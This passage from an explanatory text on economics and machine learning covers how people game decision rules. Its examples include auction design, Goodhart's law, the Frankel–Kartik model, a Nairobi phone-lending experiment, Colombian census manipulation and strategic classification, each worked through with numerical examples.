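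These tests involve only two bidders, and computing an equilibrium becomes much harder with more. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating a large group of similar bidders as if it were infinite, so that each bidder responds to the overall distribution of bids instead of to particular rivals. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of bidders, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 bidders than with 100. In several kinds of repeated auction, the method found rules that earned substantially more than first-price rules.

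Both programs calculate revenue on the assumption that bidders reach an equilibrium, or at least a point where no small change in strategy would help them. Advertisers on Xandr took weeks or months to adjust to a first-price auction, even though its rules can be stated in one sentence. A rule encoded in a neural network would be even harder for bidders to work out, unless they had similar software to bid for them.

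## What happens to an action once rewards depend on it?

Researchers who infer bidders' values from their bids account for how bidders respond to the auction's rules. Many organisations make no such adjustment when they use people's behaviour to make decisions. They find an action that correlated with a trait in past data, then reward people who take it. For example, a lender might notice that people who make many phone calls tend to earn more, and offer frequent callers larger loans. Some borrowers will then make extra calls to get more money, which will make the number of calls a worse guide to income. This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

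### Two ways to get a high score

Actions can still provide information when people game them. If every borrower made ten extra calls, the lender could subtract ten from each total. In Spence's job market model, workers study only because employers reward it, but their education still reveals their ability.

A problem arises when people also differ in how easily they can inflate the action. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, call this second difference *gaming ability*. For example, a search engine is meant to rank websites by relevance but has only their text and other data to go on. A site may look relevant because it is, or because its owner is good at search engine optimisation.

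In their model, a person has a trait t, which the designer wants to estimate, and a gaming ability k. The designer sees an action a and estimates the trait as b × a, where b is the weight the rule puts on the action. People want the estimate to be as high as possible. Inflating the action by d costs d²/2k, so each further unit costs d/k and raises the estimate by b. People stop when the two are equal, at d = bk. The observed action is therefore

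a = t + bk.

Let t and k be differences from the average, since the designer can subtract any inflation shared by everyone. With a weight of 0.5, a person with a trait 1 above average and average gaming ability takes an action of 1, and so does a person with an average trait and gaming ability 2 above average. Both are making their best choice, so the rule has no incentive problem in the usual sense, but the designer cannot tell them apart.

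### Fitting, refitting and committing

Suppose the trait has variance 1 and gaming ability has variance 2, and the two are independent. The estimate misses the trait by b(t + bk) − t, which equals b²k − (1 − b)t, so the mean squared error is

(1 − b)² + 2b⁴.

The first term is the error from giving the action too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. Part of the total error is unavoidable given how people behave, because the action no longer reveals the trait exactly. The rest comes from using a weight that doesn't suit the data.

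| How the designer sets the weight | Weight b | Unavoidable error | Error from an unsuitable weight | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the action | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fits it before anyone games | 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Refits it until it is stable | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.375 |

Before any rewards, the action equals the trait, so the data support a weight of 1. Once people respond to that weight, the error is 2, twice what it would be if the designer ignored the action.

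A designer who notices the problem can collect new data and refit the weight. When people respond to a weight of b, the best weight for the resulting data is 1/(1 + 2b²). Starting from a weight of 1, the first refit gives 0.33. People then game much less, so the next refit gives 0.82, and the two after that give 0.43 and 0.73. The weight slowly settles at 0.59, which is the best weight for the data it produces. If the variance of gaming ability were above 4 instead of 2, the weight would swing back and forth forever.

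Setting the weight below its stable value of 0.59 reduces the total error. Lowering it to 0.58, for example, makes people game less, which cuts the unavoidable error by about 0.008. The weight is then slightly too low for the data, but this adds less than 0.001, because small departures from the best fit barely increase the error. The total error keeps falling until the weight reaches 0.5.

At that point the data support a weight of 0.67, but the designer has to keep it at 0.5. Switching to 0.67 would reduce the error from 0.375 to 0.33 until people adjusted their behavior, then raise it to 0.51. The designer therefore gets more accurate estimates by committing to a lower weight than the data seem to justify. The lower weight also reduces the burden of gaming, which rises with the square of the weight and so is 28% lower at 0.5 than at 0.59.

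Frankel and Kartik prove that the best committed weight is always below any positive stable one. When the trait and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best committed weight is at least about 79% of the stable weight, however severe the gaming. Commitment can matter much more if people with a high trait tend to be poor at gaming. This might happen on a shopping platform if the sellers who buy fake reviews also cut corners on quality.

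A dominant search engine may be able to commit to giving data less weight than it supports, but a bank with many competitors probably can't. If it did this with credit records, rivals that gave them full weight would make better lending decisions. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest reading the stable weight as a prediction of what a competitive market will do, and the lower weight as a possible aim for regulation. They consider only rules that are linear in the action, and the designer in their model cares about accuracy but not about the money or effort people spend on gaming.

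### Gaming a phone app in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a committed rule of this kind on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app imitated those of digital lenders, which decide how much to lend based on how applicants use their phones. Such lenders usually keep their formulas secret, but one fraudster spent several months working out a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

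The app gave each participant a new challenge every week. In some weeks they earned the same whatever they did, which showed the researchers how they normally used their phones. In others the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, to show how easily people could change it. For example, it might pay 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if a formula classified them as, say, high earners. The researchers randomly varied the formula and whether participants could see it.

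The standard formula used the weights that best fitted people's normal behaviour. The alternative used the weights that would best fit people's behaviour after they had responded to those same weights. For high earners, the two formulas paid the following amounts, in cents:

| Behaviour | Standard formula | Formula that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
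| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

Texting is easy to change. According to the estimated costs, the standard formula would lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only one more call. The alternative therefore puts much less weight on texts sent than the standard formula does, and nearly the same weight on calls.

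The next table gives the typical error in dollars, which is the gap between what a formula paid people and what it should have paid given their true characteristics. It combines all the characteristics the researchers tested.

| Situation | Standard formula | Formula that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
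| Reward, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The standard formula was slightly better than the alternative when nobody had a reason to game it. When participants could see the formula, the alternative's error was 11% lower than the standard formula's, a statistically significant difference. Compared with keeping the standard formula secret, publishing it raised the error by 23%, while publishing the alternative raised it by 9%.

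Secrecy did protect the formulas during the experiment. When participants knew the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with only 39% when they didn't. But the experiment lasted only a few months and the rewards were small, so participants had less time and less reason to work out the formula than the fraudster did.

The results also support the idea that differences in gaming ability cause much of the formulas' error. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their behaviour twice as easily as those at the 10th. When Björkegren and colleagues left the unexplained part of these differences out of their model, it predicted the formulas' errors no better than assuming that nobody would game.

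Refitting did badly in their simulations. In one, half of the people could game ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on past data and about 4,200 once in use. After a thousand rounds of refitting, it was still alternating between errors of about 1,100 and 8,400. The rule designed to account for gaming had an error of about 7, while a rule that didn't use behaviour would have had an error of about 10. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting did almost as well as the rule designed for gaming after about four rounds, then got worse.

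The experiment may overstate how much the alternative would help in general. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) says that the researchers chose characteristics to test partly because the two formulas differed enough on them. This selection favours cases where gaming matters. For income alone, the alternative's advantage was not statistically significant. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or in scores on a reasoning test.

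### Changing the record in Colombia

People sometimes change the record of an action instead of the action itself. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites an Indonesian experiment that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a government census. In a later survey, people under-reported owning one by 16%, apparently to seem poorer.

Someone other than the person described may also change the record. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied a Colombian census of poor households that ran from 1994 to 2003. The data for poorer urban neighbourhoods cover about 18 million people. The census gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education, income and family members. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Local governments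 conducted the interviews.

In the early years, many people thought that having an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before local elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to local officials. From 1998, the data show a sudden drop in the number of families between scores just below the cutoff and scores just above it, and this drop grew over time. Independent household surveys from 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, show no such drop.

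Camacho and Conover also looked for families with nearly identical answers. One municipality had recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. In total, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar records. Of these, 97% fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of people in a national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores usually matched the recorded answers, so most of the cheating involved changing the answers rather than the final score.

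Lying by households could not easily explain these patterns, because the matching families lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same interview supervisor. Local politicians had a motive, since they could offer eligibility in return for votes. The gap at the cutoff was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only for interviews in the six months before the next election. Whether a family got a low score therefore depended on its value to a politician as well as on its poverty.

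In a rough calculation, Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. They acknowledge that some of these people may have been in real need, in which case the formula was flawed. The government introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept its formula secret.

### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study similar problems under the name *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a "Contestant", who knows the rule, can spend money or effort to change their features before the decision. The Jury wants its decision to be right for the Contestant's original features.

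Suppose a bank wants to lend to people whose natural credit score is at least 60. A loan is worth 10 to a borrower, and raising the score costs 1 per point without making the borrower any more likely to repay. If the bank sets the cutoff at 60, everyone with a natural score of 50 or more will get a loan. Like the university whose applicants take coaching, the bank can correct for this by raising the cutoff, in this case to 70, which only people with a natural score of at least 60 will find worth reaching.

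But people with natural scores between 60 and 70 now have to spend to raise their scores and get a loan they deserved from the start. If scores are evenly spread, they spend 5 each on average, half of what the loan is worth to them. A bank that cares only about accuracy will still choose the higher cutoff, because it doesn't bear this cost.

The burden is worse if some people find it harder to raise their scores. In a group that pays 2 per point, reaching a cutoff of 70 is worthwhile only for people with a natural score of at least 65, so the bank wrongly rejects those between 60 and 65. Lowering the cutoff to 65 would fix this, but people who pay 1 per point could then get a loan with a natural score of only 55, so no single cutoff is right for both groups.

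Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as they do for this bank. They also proved that the general problem is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result. It shows that no fast general method can find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change would improve, unless a whole class of similar search problems can also be solved quickly.

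Gaming also makes it harder to learn from past data. The usual method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a sample, which for the bank would be a cutoff of 60. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), Zhang and Conitzer showed in 2021 that this method can fail when people game the rule, even in simple cases where it would otherwise work.

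The bank could also check some applicants, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes adding the risk of an audit to these models. Suppose the bank keeps the cutoff at 60, audits 30% of applicants, and cancels the loan and charges 20 if it finds an inflated score. An applicant with a natural score of 59 pays 1 to reach the cutoff, gets a loan worth 10 with probability 0.7, and pays the fine with probability 0.3. The expected gain is 7 − 6 − 1 = 0, and anyone with a lower score would lose money on average. People with natural scores of 60 or more don't have to do anything to qualify. The bank has to pay for the audits, and they work only if it can tell inflated scores from real ones.

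### Gaming and real improvement

Rewarding an action can also change the trait itself. A borrower who raises a credit score by paying off debts may become more likely to repay, while one who raises it by opening or closing accounts does not. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the assumption, made in early work on strategic classification, that every change is gaming. It describes how other researchers use cause and effect to draw the distinction, counting a change as an improvement if the feature helps cause the outcome and as gaming if the two are merely correlated. Past data may show the same correlation in both cases, so a designer may need experiments or other knowledge to tell them apart.

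The distinction changes the best weight in the earlier example. Suppose half of each person's response to the reward is a real increase in the trait. The mean squared error is then (1 − b)² + 2b²(b − 1/2)², so the best weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71 and the error falls from 0.375 to 0.13. If the whole response were real, a weight of 1 would give perfect estimates. Frankel and Kartik also note that their advice can reverse if the designer cares enough about gaming ability itself. For example, a college might value an applicant's ability to prepare for a test.

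The rule can also affect which kind of effort people choose. Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's exam and homework marks by 2 points each. An hour of memorising old exam answers raises only the exam mark, by 3 points, and an hour of copying homework raises only the homework mark, also by 3. If the teacher counts only the exam, students will memorise answers. If the teacher adds the two marks together, an hour of studying raises the total by 4 points and an hour of either shortcut raises it by 3, so students will study.

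This stops working if the shortcuts are too effective. If each added 5 points an hour, half an hour of memorising and half an hour of copying would raise both marks by 2.5 points, more than an hour of studying would. Any rule that rewarded higher marks would then favour the shortcuts. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, which summarises work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, gives an exact condition for when a rule can encourage a chosen kind of effort, and shows that if any reasonable rule can, a simple weighted sum can too. So if no weights work, the teacher needs different assignments, because a more complicated formula won't help.

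Researchers have also begun to study how to learn a rule from data when people can genuinely improve, which can be easier than when nobody changes. Suppose the bank knows only that the score needed to repay a loan is between 58 and 62, and that borrowers can raise their scores by up to 10 points in ways that make them more likely to repay. If it sets the cutoff at 62, everyone with a score of at least 52 will reach it and be able to repay, and the bank will correctly reject everyone else without learning the exact standard. If the borrowers were only gaming, however, this cutoff would let in people with natural scores as low as 52, and those below the true standard would be unable to repay.
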